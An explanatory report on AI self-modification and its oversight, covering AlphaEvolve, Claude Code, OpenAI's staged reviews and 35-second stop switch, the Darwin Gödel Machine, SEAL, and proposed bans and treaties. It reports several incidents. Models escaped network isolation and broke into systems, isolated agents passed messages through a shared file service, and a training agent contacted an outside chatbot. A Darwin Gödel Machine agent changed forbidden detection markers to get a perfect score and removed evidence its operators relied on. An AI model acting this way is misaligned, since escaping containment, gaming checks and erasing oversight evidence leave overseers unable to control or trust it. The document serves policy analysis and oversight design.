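AlphaEvolve normally changes the user's program, not its own. With an optional feature, the language model can also suggest instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions in a second database alongside the solutions. This lets the system edit a small part of its improvement procedure, but the evaluation function and the loop stay as people wrote them.

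### Savings in Google's data centres and in Gemini's training

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports four results from Google's own systems:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | Runs 23% faster and cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
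| FlashAttention, code for a common calculation in language models | Runs up to 32.5% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU, Google's own AI chip | Does the same job without some unnecessary bits |

The data-centre rule had already been in use for over a year. It deals with machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, but still have processor time to spare. In a group of 1,000 similar machines, a 0.7% saving is equivalent to seven extra machines.

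The training result comes closest to self-improvement, but the 23% speedup is easy to mistake for a speedup of training as a whole. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if this reduced total training time by 1%, the code must have accounted for only about 5% of that total. Even eliminating the code's running time would have saved no more than about 5%, and any gains beyond that would have to come from other parts of the training program.

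Faster training also doesn't by itself make a better model, but it lets Google train the same model more cheaply or use the savings for more training. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger language models, so a feedback loop is possible in principle. AlphaEvolve would speed up training, the savings would help produce a stronger Gemini, and the stronger Gemini would improve AlphaEvolve. The announcement gives a figure only for the first step.

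A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. These figures measure speedups on particular jobs, not the share of all AI research that AI now does.

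### What people did before the code went into use

People made some of the most important decisions before each search began, choosing the problem, the code AlphaEvolve could change and the definition of a good result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining their goals and scores as early results exposed constraints they had not thought of.

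The clearest case of people checking a search's result was the TPU circuit. Google required the new design to pass tests showing that it still worked correctly, and VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip's designers validated it before it went into an upcoming chip. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, later described one of AlphaEvolve's circuits as "counterintuitive". People can safely use a circuit they find counterintuitive because they can check its outputs against those of the old one.

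A rule for assigning jobs has no such exact standard, because a rule that works well on last year's jobs may do badly on next year's. Google DeepMind instead emphasises that engineers can read and debug the code AlphaEvolve wrote, and predict what it will do. Readable code makes a careful human review possible, but it isn't evidence that one took place.

Some customers describe a similar division of work, in which AlphaEvolve narrows down the possibilities and people decide what to install. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, told InfoQ (2026) that its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

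### A coding agent that writes its own next version

AlphaEvolve works on problems whose solutions can be scored numerically. Most software development has no such score, and developers use general coding agents for it. According to Roesner and Kohno, one of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, has written a substantial part of its own later versions, with human review.

Claude Code's lasting changes to its own scaffold count as self-modification under the definition used here once Anthropic releases the new version. They differ from the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes in who makes the decisions, since an Anthropic engineer may have thought of a new feature, asked Claude Code to write it and then decided whether to keep it. The percentage of lines written by AI would not show who made these decisions, because an agent could write 90% of the code without contributing any of the ideas.

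"Human-reviewed" can also mean several things. Suppose that a coding agent submits 500 changes for the next release, and that one of them accidentally removes a permission check. The chance that people will notice depends on the kind of review:

- If an engineer reads every change, someone at least sees the faulty code, though a tired reader may miss the problem.
- If an engineer reads a random sample of 50, there is a 90% chance that the faulty change isn't among them.
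- If the company relies on automated tests, it catches the fault only if someone has written a test for that permission.
- If a manager approves the finished release from a summary, the fault may not appear in the summary at all.

All four involve people, and a company could combine them, for example by having engineers read every change to security code and a sample of the rest. So even if we know that people review Claude Code's work, we don't know how much of it they read. This matters more as agents write more code, because a team that once read everything may have to start reading only a sample.

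### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes approval at the level of whole models and divides their development into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

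During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments without internet access. The company says it can't yet rely on alignment alone, meaning training a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm. It also acknowledges that a model takes a huge number of actions during training that no person reviews individually. Some research projects are also too large for anyone to read every step as it happens. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The company therefore uses automated systems to monitor the models.

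In the next stage, staff use the model for ordinary work, and it has far more access, including to the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get around safety restrictions. It also replays records of work with Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model would behave in the same situations. When staff use Codex with the model, they must generally turn on Auto-Review, which looks for potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. This is review by exception, in which a person considers only the flagged actions and the rest go ahead.

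Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations and automated attacks, and re-examines warnings from staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models, but the company makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

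These reviews take place between stages, when training has already changed the weights many times. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued for an earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that other high-risk industries use. OpenAI called this an aim and said it was still working on the rules.

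A safety case would let people approve or refuse a training run, but they still wouldn't approve each update within it. The training program would make those updates automatically, as it does in SEAL.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the barriers separating them from the internet and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another left messages in a shared file service. OpenAI tightened its controls afterward.

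In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

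According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company also built a central switch that halts model output within 35 seconds once someone decides to intervene. The switch covers every research job in which a model produces output, including the attempts that a model makes during training. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on a researcher remembering to include a stop command in a particular program. If the switch itself fails, the models stop as well.

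This addresses one worry about self-modifying agents, that a new version might rewrite the code behind its own stop button. An agent that can edit only its own scaffold can't reach this switch, but one that escapes its sandbox, as OpenAI's did in July, might be able to attack it, so the switch depends on the isolation around it.

The 35 seconds also begin only when someone has decided to stop the job, so a faster switch would not shorten the time before that decision. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's account, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response took much longer than the rule allows.

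OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. Its systems now halt a job automatically, without waiting for a human decision, if they detect that a model in training has reached the internet. In other cases, someone still has to recognise the problem. Halting a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, so if an agent has added faulty code to a shared program, the code stays there until somebody removes it.

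### Products that store notes and products that change their weights

In its reviews, OpenAI assumes that people use the same model it tested. That would no longer be true if a product updated its own weights during use.

Many descriptions of AI products that "learn" do not distinguish changes to the weights from changes to the scaffold. When an assistant saves a customer's preferences between sessions, only its scaffold changes. The weights stay the same, and the saved note is included in the prompt in later sessions. If the customer deletes the note, it no longer affects later sessions.

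A company may also train its next model on conversations it has collected. The weights then change as a result of use, but only in a training run that the company starts, and the company can test the new model before releasing it. A product that updated its weights directly, as SEAL does in the laboratory, would skip that test. After a week of updates, it could behave differently from the model that passed the safety tests, and a customer might not be able to reverse the change by deleting a single note.

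Google's AlphaEvolve and Anthropic's Claude Code write code, and OpenAI describes training as part of the research stage, before staff or customers use the model. None of these examples involves a product that keeps learning after release. A company that wanted this would need a different kind of approval, such as an automatic test after every update or a limit on how much the weights may change.

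### The Center for AI Safety's charge against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day OpenAI published its account, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives criticised Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement points out that Anthropic has described recursively self-improving AI as something that could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

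The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement and released it the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The signatories include Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Nate Soares, who worked on the Löbian obstacle and is now president of MIRI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86*, an issue of the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

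*‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's more specific charges. The center says Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages. It also says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause development even if its competitors did not, and it accuses the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

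The statement's introduction accuses Anthropic's rivals of joining the same race. It singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as safety-minded, so the charge is partly one of hypocrisy. The statement doesn't identify a specific self-improving system or measure how far Anthropic has progressed. An agent that writes much of its own code is relevant evidence, but the evidence of a race towards recursive self-improvement would be stronger if each version of Claude Code also made development of the next one noticeably faster or better.

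Anthropic had defended its position three months earlier, when OpenAI announced its August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed and argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

That argument predates the statement, but it is relevant to the charge about pausing. Anthropic may never need to stop if its safeguards work as well as it believes, but the promise it dropped was meant for the case in which they don't. Without that promise, outsiders have to trust the company to decide to stop while its competitors continue.

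## What proposed bans forbid, and which systems they would cover

A law against uncontrolled self-improvement would apply even to companies unwilling to stop. Scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress have proposed several such rules since 2024, but none is law. The proposals differ in what triggers the ban, who can give permission and what stays legal, and some don't mention self-modification.

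### The Beijing statement of March 2024

Scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines for AI at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. One says that an AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so an AI that trained its own successor without that approval and assistance would break it even if it never changed itself.

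The words "be able to" mean that this proposal bans an ability, even if the system never uses it. Taken literally, the ban covers any coding agent that can write a useful change to its scaffold and has permission to save it. An operator could comply by removing that permission.

The scientists also required "assistance", which is more than consent. A person who only clicks "approve" on a finished change has hardly helped to make it. The scientists did not specify whether a person must approve each change, each run or each new product. They also did not specify who that person must be, so a company's own engineer would presumably qualify. They listed no exemptions and set no minimum size for an improvement.

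The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), instead describes the rule as a ban on developing systems that can "autonomously" improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) could be banned under one version and allowed under the other. It modified agents for about two weeks without human intervention, which is autonomous in the ordinary sense, but its researchers had approved the run and built most of what it needed.

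Developers would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a red line.

### A Narrow Path (2024) and the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025)

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, assumes that AI could cause human extinction and proposes a response meant to work for at least 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AI may improve other AIs. This is much broader than a ban on an AI improving itself. It would cover AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training code, and a version of SEAL in which one model writes the training data for another.

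ControlAI's policy applies only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. This exempts ordinary software such as spreadsheets and web browsers but covers every large language model. The DGM's scaffolds are harder to classify. A found system wrote the later versions and a search program selected which to keep, so they were neither written by a person nor calculated by an optimiser.

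The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not specify any red lines, but its FAQ gives several examples, including a ban on "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Unlike the Beijing wording, this example would allow small self-improvements, though it does not define "significantly". It also does not require human assistance, so authorization alone would be enough. The example covers development as well as deployment, so it would apply to laboratory experiments.

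The campaign doesn't endorse any of its examples. Segerie, one of its two lead organisers, called the exact wording "pretty finicky" and argued that it must be worked out in a dedicated negotiation.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how negotiators might decide what to ban. They would first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The post suggests that a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without approval may be easier to define than a ban on seeking power, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. That is true of copying, since a second set of weights either exists or doesn't, but improvement is harder to identify. In the earlier example of the search tool, the company couldn't tell from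 its test whether the new agent was really better.

The same post concedes that developers probably cannot prove that systems based on large language models will stay within a red line. A narrowly worded rule that requires developers to prove compliance could therefore block far more than the behaviour it describes.

### MIRI's draft treaties (2025)

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent superintelligence by limiting the computing power and research that could lead to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

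Both texts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs:

- Training that uses more than 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Training that uses less than 10^22 FLOP needs neither.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum.

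The website draft sets a lower maximum of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model and puts an international agency in charge of approval. Before a monitored run, the developer must report the training code and give the agency's staff access to the data. If the agency doesn't reply or ask for more time within 30 days, the run may go ahead. With a two-thirds vote, the agency's council can exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

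Self-modification doesn't trigger either set of thresholds. The website draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, which include its weights. It also restricts research into better ways to create frontier models, the most advanced ones, but exempts methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". The DGM and Hyperagents use frozen models, so both could keep rewriting their scaffolds.

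SEAL does change weights, but it uses little computation. Its main experiment took two rounds of about six hours each on two H100 processors. That is at most 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming the full speed that the website draft gives for an H100, and less than a hundredth of the amount that would require approval. But the draft's restrictions on research have no minimum amount of computation, and data generation is among the methods they cover. The agency could therefore ban research into better versions of SEAL while anyone remained free to run the existing one.

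Another clause covers AI paradigms beyond machine learning, which would restrict work on a Gödel machine, although nobody has built one. A clause on more efficient AI chips would restrict AlphaEvolve's work on Google's TPUs, and it would apply equally to a human engineer who had the same idea.

Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because they want to halt development before any AI can do a substantial part of AI research. Once such a system exists, they write, governments would also have to control how people use trained models, which would be more invasive. That plan was easier to defend in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, according to company figures cited in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, though engineers still usually supplied the goals.

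### Bills and drafts in the US Congress (2026)

Several American proposals from 2026 would monitor AI developers or make them responsible for safety in general. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, outlines a Great American AI Act that defines "model weight", "material modification" and "substantial modification". Those definitions could determine whether a model with a rewritten scaffold counts as modified. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, later introduced part of the draft as a separate bill. That bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

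A House bill from August is more relevant to self-improving AI but forbids nothing. It would help federal evaluators better understand how well models can conduct AI research on their own, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

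Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further, proposing to ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 23 September 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

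Their summary doesn't mention self-modification, but it extends the first definition to a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. A weak system might therefore qualify if a better scaffold would make it strong enough.

Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act is the only one of these bills that Stan or the other reports describe as a ban on self-improvement itself. It would forbid models that recursively self-improve. It would also forbid models from changing their main goals, or the controls that contain them or shut them down, without human involvement. Both bans would apply until the government had safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity. Only the government could give permission, whereas the Beijing statement would let a company's own engineer do so. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.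 Khanna based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including MIRI.

This wording comes from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, so the bill itself may define the terms more precisely. Which systems the wording covers depends largely on what "recursively" means. If it means only that each version helps produce the next, the wording covers the DGM and perhaps Anthropic's work on Claude Code. If it means that a system revises its own improvement procedure and then uses the revised one, the wording clearly covers Hyperagents but only partly covers the DGM.

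### The wording applied to five cases

The four questions from the beginning bring out the differences that matter for these rules:

| System | What changes? | What proposes the change? | What decides whether to keep it? | Who set the goal, and who can stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any part of the program, including its goal | A proof searcher | A proof that switching is better | The designer sets the first goal; the design has no step for human approval |
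| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | o1 suggests it and the parent agent writes it | A fixed program, which keeps any child that can still edit code | The researchers |
| SEAL | Weights | The model writes training data and a training program computes the update | A fixed rule based on test scores | The researchers |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold, including the instructions for self-modification | The meta agent | A fixed program outside the agent | The researchers |
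| AI-written code at developers | Scaffolds, chips and the programs that train later models | A coding agent, often at an engineer's request | Engineers, automated tests or both | The company |

Applied to the same five cases, the proposals lead to very different results:

| System | Beijing statement | MIRI website draft | Khanna's bill, as summarised | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
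| Gödel machine | Banned | Research restricted | Banned | Banned only if capable enough |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Depends on whether approving the run is enough | Allowed | Banned if "model" includes the scaffold and "recursively" has the broad meaning | Below the capability limit |
| SEAL | Depends on whether approving the run is enough | Run allowed, research possibly restricted | Depends on "recursively" | Below the capability limit |
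| Hyperagents | The most doubtful of the three experiments | Allowed | Banned if "model" includes the scaffold | Below the capability limit |
| AI-written code at developers | Allowed where people approve and help | Restricted if it makes training or chips more efficient | Depends on "recursively" | Paused along with other advanced AI development |

The MIRI draft and the Beijing statement are nearly opposites. The MIRI draft would restrict efficiency gains that engineers at AI companies approve, but not experiments in which no person approves each change. The draft suits its purpose of stopping powerful AI of any origin, but adopting it would not ban self-modification.

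### Does approving a run approve every change in it?

The researchers who ran the DGM approved a process that produced 80 modified agents, but they did not approve each agent. The most important question of interpretation is whether approving only the process satisfies the Beijing statement, because the answer would also apply to SEAL, Hyperagents and ordinary training.

There is a good argument that approving a run counts as "explicit human approval". Training a model involves a vast number of small updates to its weights, and nobody could examine each one. If the statement required approval of every update, it would ban nearly all machine learning, which its signatories are very unlikely to have intended. Approving a run must therefore be enough in at least some cases. The DGM's researchers also chose the tests, wrote the rules for keeping agents and could end the run at any time, which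 seems to count as assistance too.

On the other hand, people can only approve what they can reasonably foresee. In the experiment on invented tool calls, the researchers told the agents not to change the markers used to detect those calls. One agent changed the markers anyway and received a perfect score. The researchers had approved the run, but it would be strange to say they had approved a change they had forbidden.

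The MIRI website draft contains a compromise that applies only to training runs. The agency approves the procedure beforehand, along with a set of small modifications that the developer may make during the run but must report as they happen. The operator of a coding agent could similarly approve new tools and prompts in advance and require a person to review any other change.

Under this approach, approval of a run covers the changes the operator described, as long as the agent cannot alter the checks that enforce the description. Approval would cover most of the DGM's changes. Hyperagents is a less certain case because its meta agent rewrites the instructions that produce later changes, so the person who approves generation 1 doesn't know what instructions generation 50 will use.

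Approving each change individually would be manageable in these experiments. Eighty changes in two weeks is about six a day, which one engineer could read. SEAL's main experiment would need only two approvals, one at the end of each round, because the weights from its inner loop are temporary. But an update to the weights is harder to review than a change to code, because it is a long list of numbers. The person approving it could read the 50 winning self-edits and the test results, but would still have to guess what else the model had learned.

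### Frozen weights and an edited scaffold

Khanna's bill, as Stan describes it, refers to "models", and the MIRI texts regulate training. A scaffold that rewrites its own code while the model stays frozen could fall outside both. The Beijing scientists used the term "AI system", which usually includes the scaffold.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, by Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and two colleagues at the company OnCorps, argues for including the scaffold. The September 2026 paper points out that AI companies already test models with good scaffolds under their safety frameworks, but mostly schedule new tests after training events, such as the end of a training run. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between two such events, there may be no test of what it can now do.

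The argument starts with some simple arithmetic. Suppose that V is the quality of an agent's work on a scale from 0 to 1, and that each round of revision t raises it by η_t. All the gains together cannot exceed the room that was left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts at 0.4 out of a maximum of 1 can gain at most 0.6, which would take 12 rounds at 0.05 per round. If its present tools limit it to 0.7, it can gain only 0.3, and its progress will slow sooner.

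A frozen model also has a final limit, the best result it could achieve with any scaffold it is able to build. If this is 0.9, a new tool could raise the agent's limit from 0.7 towards 0.9 without changing the weights, so an auditor who looked only at the weights would find no change. The paper's example is an agent that writes a script for running a test in isolation and keeps it, so that in later rounds it can check repairs that it couldn't check before.

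The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion relies on an assumption that a scaffold really can extend what a frozen model is able to reach. Bobadilla-Suarez and his colleagues propose an experiment to test this, which they have not run. They would keep the model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. no tools;
2. the ability to run tests;
3. the ability to search or retrieve code as well;
4. the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds.

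For each scaffold, they would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If this share stayed the same with every scaffold, better tools would only help the agent reach the same solutions sooner, and checking the model alone would miss nothing on these tasks.

The paper's data are inconclusive. In tests on 55 software problems, Claude Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 in the first measured step to 0.029 in the third, as the arithmetic predicts. But the unsolved problems also became fewer and harder, which could also explain the drop. In 401 sessions of real AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed tended to fall over a session, as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools.

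The DGM's results fill part of this gap. Its improved scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on software tasks without changing the model's weights. These results don't show whether the model could already have solved the extra tasks with enough attempts. That may not matter much to a regulator, because an agent that succeeds three times as often is more capable in practice, and auditors should notice the improvement.

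A scaffold contains the agent's memory, so a ban that covers scaffolds could stop an AI office assistant from saving notes unless the ban included a minimum size or an exemption for stored facts. That exemption would be difficult to write because stored facts can contain instructions.

### Choosing the data when people choose the test

SEAL raises a different question, because the model influences its new weights only through the text it writes. The researchers chose the passages, the questions, the training program and the rule for keeping self-edits.

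Still, training on SEAL's self-edits raised accuracy far more than training on the passages alone. A model that determines what goes into its training data proposes the change to its weights, even though a separate program calculates that change.

Control of the test limits what the model can do with this influence, but only for things the test measures. The false claim about river crossings in the Harrow example could stay in the training data if no question covered it, and a more capable model could add other material that no question tested.

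Choosing the data should therefore count as self-modification, but it doesn't by itself break a rule against *unapproved* self-improvement. In the laboratory, people supplied the test and decided when to update the model. A product might instead read its customers' documents, write its own questions about them and update its weights every night. If no person decided on the data, the test or the update, it would be much closer to what the Beijing scientists described.

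### Small-scale self-improvement or ordinary search?

Supporters of a ban can argue that everything they worry about has already happened in these experiments. In the DGM, agents rewrote their own code, a program decided which versions to keep, and nobody approved the changes. The full system produced working child agents more often than a version in which the initial agent made every change. In Hyperagents, a meta agent with experience in two subjects was far better at improving agents in a third. One DGM agent removed the evidence its operators needed to check it.

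On this view, the modest scores are little reassurance, because an operator can replace the model in a scaffold with a stronger one in minutes. A loop that is harmless with a weak model may therefore not stay harmless for long. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs a *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on its form. It wants to start work before people "begin to lose meaningful control". *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* calls for a moratorium so that people can apply their judgement before an AI's development escapes their control, and estimates that this might make humanity 20% safer.

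Opponents of a ban can reply that this is automated search that uses a language model. People chose the goal, the tests and the budget, and each run ended when the budget ran out. Engineers have long used programs that try hundreds of settings for a machine-learning model and keep the best. A ban on lasting, automatic changes that raise a score would also outlaw these programs and much of the work that AI agents now do at software companies.

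In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) warns that misdirected rules could hold back innovation, including discoveries that would make AI safer. He worries even more that attention to an unlikely danger could distract regulators from likelier ones. He challenges the standard argument that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. His challenge matters for future AIs that choose their own projects, but it has little bearing on the systems discussed here. The DGM, for example, modified itself because researchers ran a program that instructed it to.

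The opponents more accurately describe how the researchers ran these experiments. But their argument depends on the limits staying where people put them, and it weakens whenever the agent becomes able to edit a test, a log or a selection rule.

### Three places to draw the line

A law could require **a person to approve each change** before the modified system runs again. This would cover the DGM and Hyperagents, and it would give a person the chance to catch a faulty change before anything was built on it. A hurried reviewer might still have approved the change that removed the markers, because the comment in the agent's code described it as a routine improvement in formatting, but a reviewer who knew what the markers were for would probably have objected. The rule would also miss harmful updates to weights, which people can't read, and it would do little about companies whose engineers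 quickly approve whatever their agents write. It would be unworkable for ordinary training unless it exempted individual updates.

**A capability threshold**, as in Sanders and Casar's bill, would exclude small experiments and cover a dangerous system even if people had written all of its code. But it takes effect only once a system is close to the limit, and a fast self-improving system might cross the limit between two tests. Regulators would also have to test each model with the best scaffold available, or a model that passed might exceed the threshold days later with new tools.

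Another obstacle is that metrics for recursive self-improvement do not yet exist, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Computing power is easier to measure, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, which is within the range that their agreement allows with approval.

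The remaining option is **a ban on editing the improvement procedure**. It would cover Hyperagents, the Gödel machine and earlier systems such as STOP, and it targets the feature that could make improvement speed up. However, it is unclear what counts as part of the procedure. When a DGM agent writes itself a better file editor, it also gets better at making its next modification, and SEAL trains its model to write better self-edits. The ban would cover both systems if read broadly, but a narrow reading may miss large gains made under fixed rules. For example, the Mendel Gödel Machine nearly doubled a small model's score on programming exercises without changing how it selected or tested agents.

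A narrower ban would forbid a system from editing anything that tests it, records its actions or stops it. Khanna's bill has a similar clause on containment and shutdown controls. As reported, the clause doesn't mention logs, although the bill would punish employees who disable logging. A rule that also covered logs would have required the DGM's researchers to prevent the agents from editing the code that wrote the markers. It would also have ruled out SICA's original design, in which the agent could rewrite the overseer that could cancel its work.

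This rule would not limit how capable a system becomes or how fast it improves. But an inspector could enforce much of it by checking which files and services the agent has permission to change, without deciding whether a change was an improvement.
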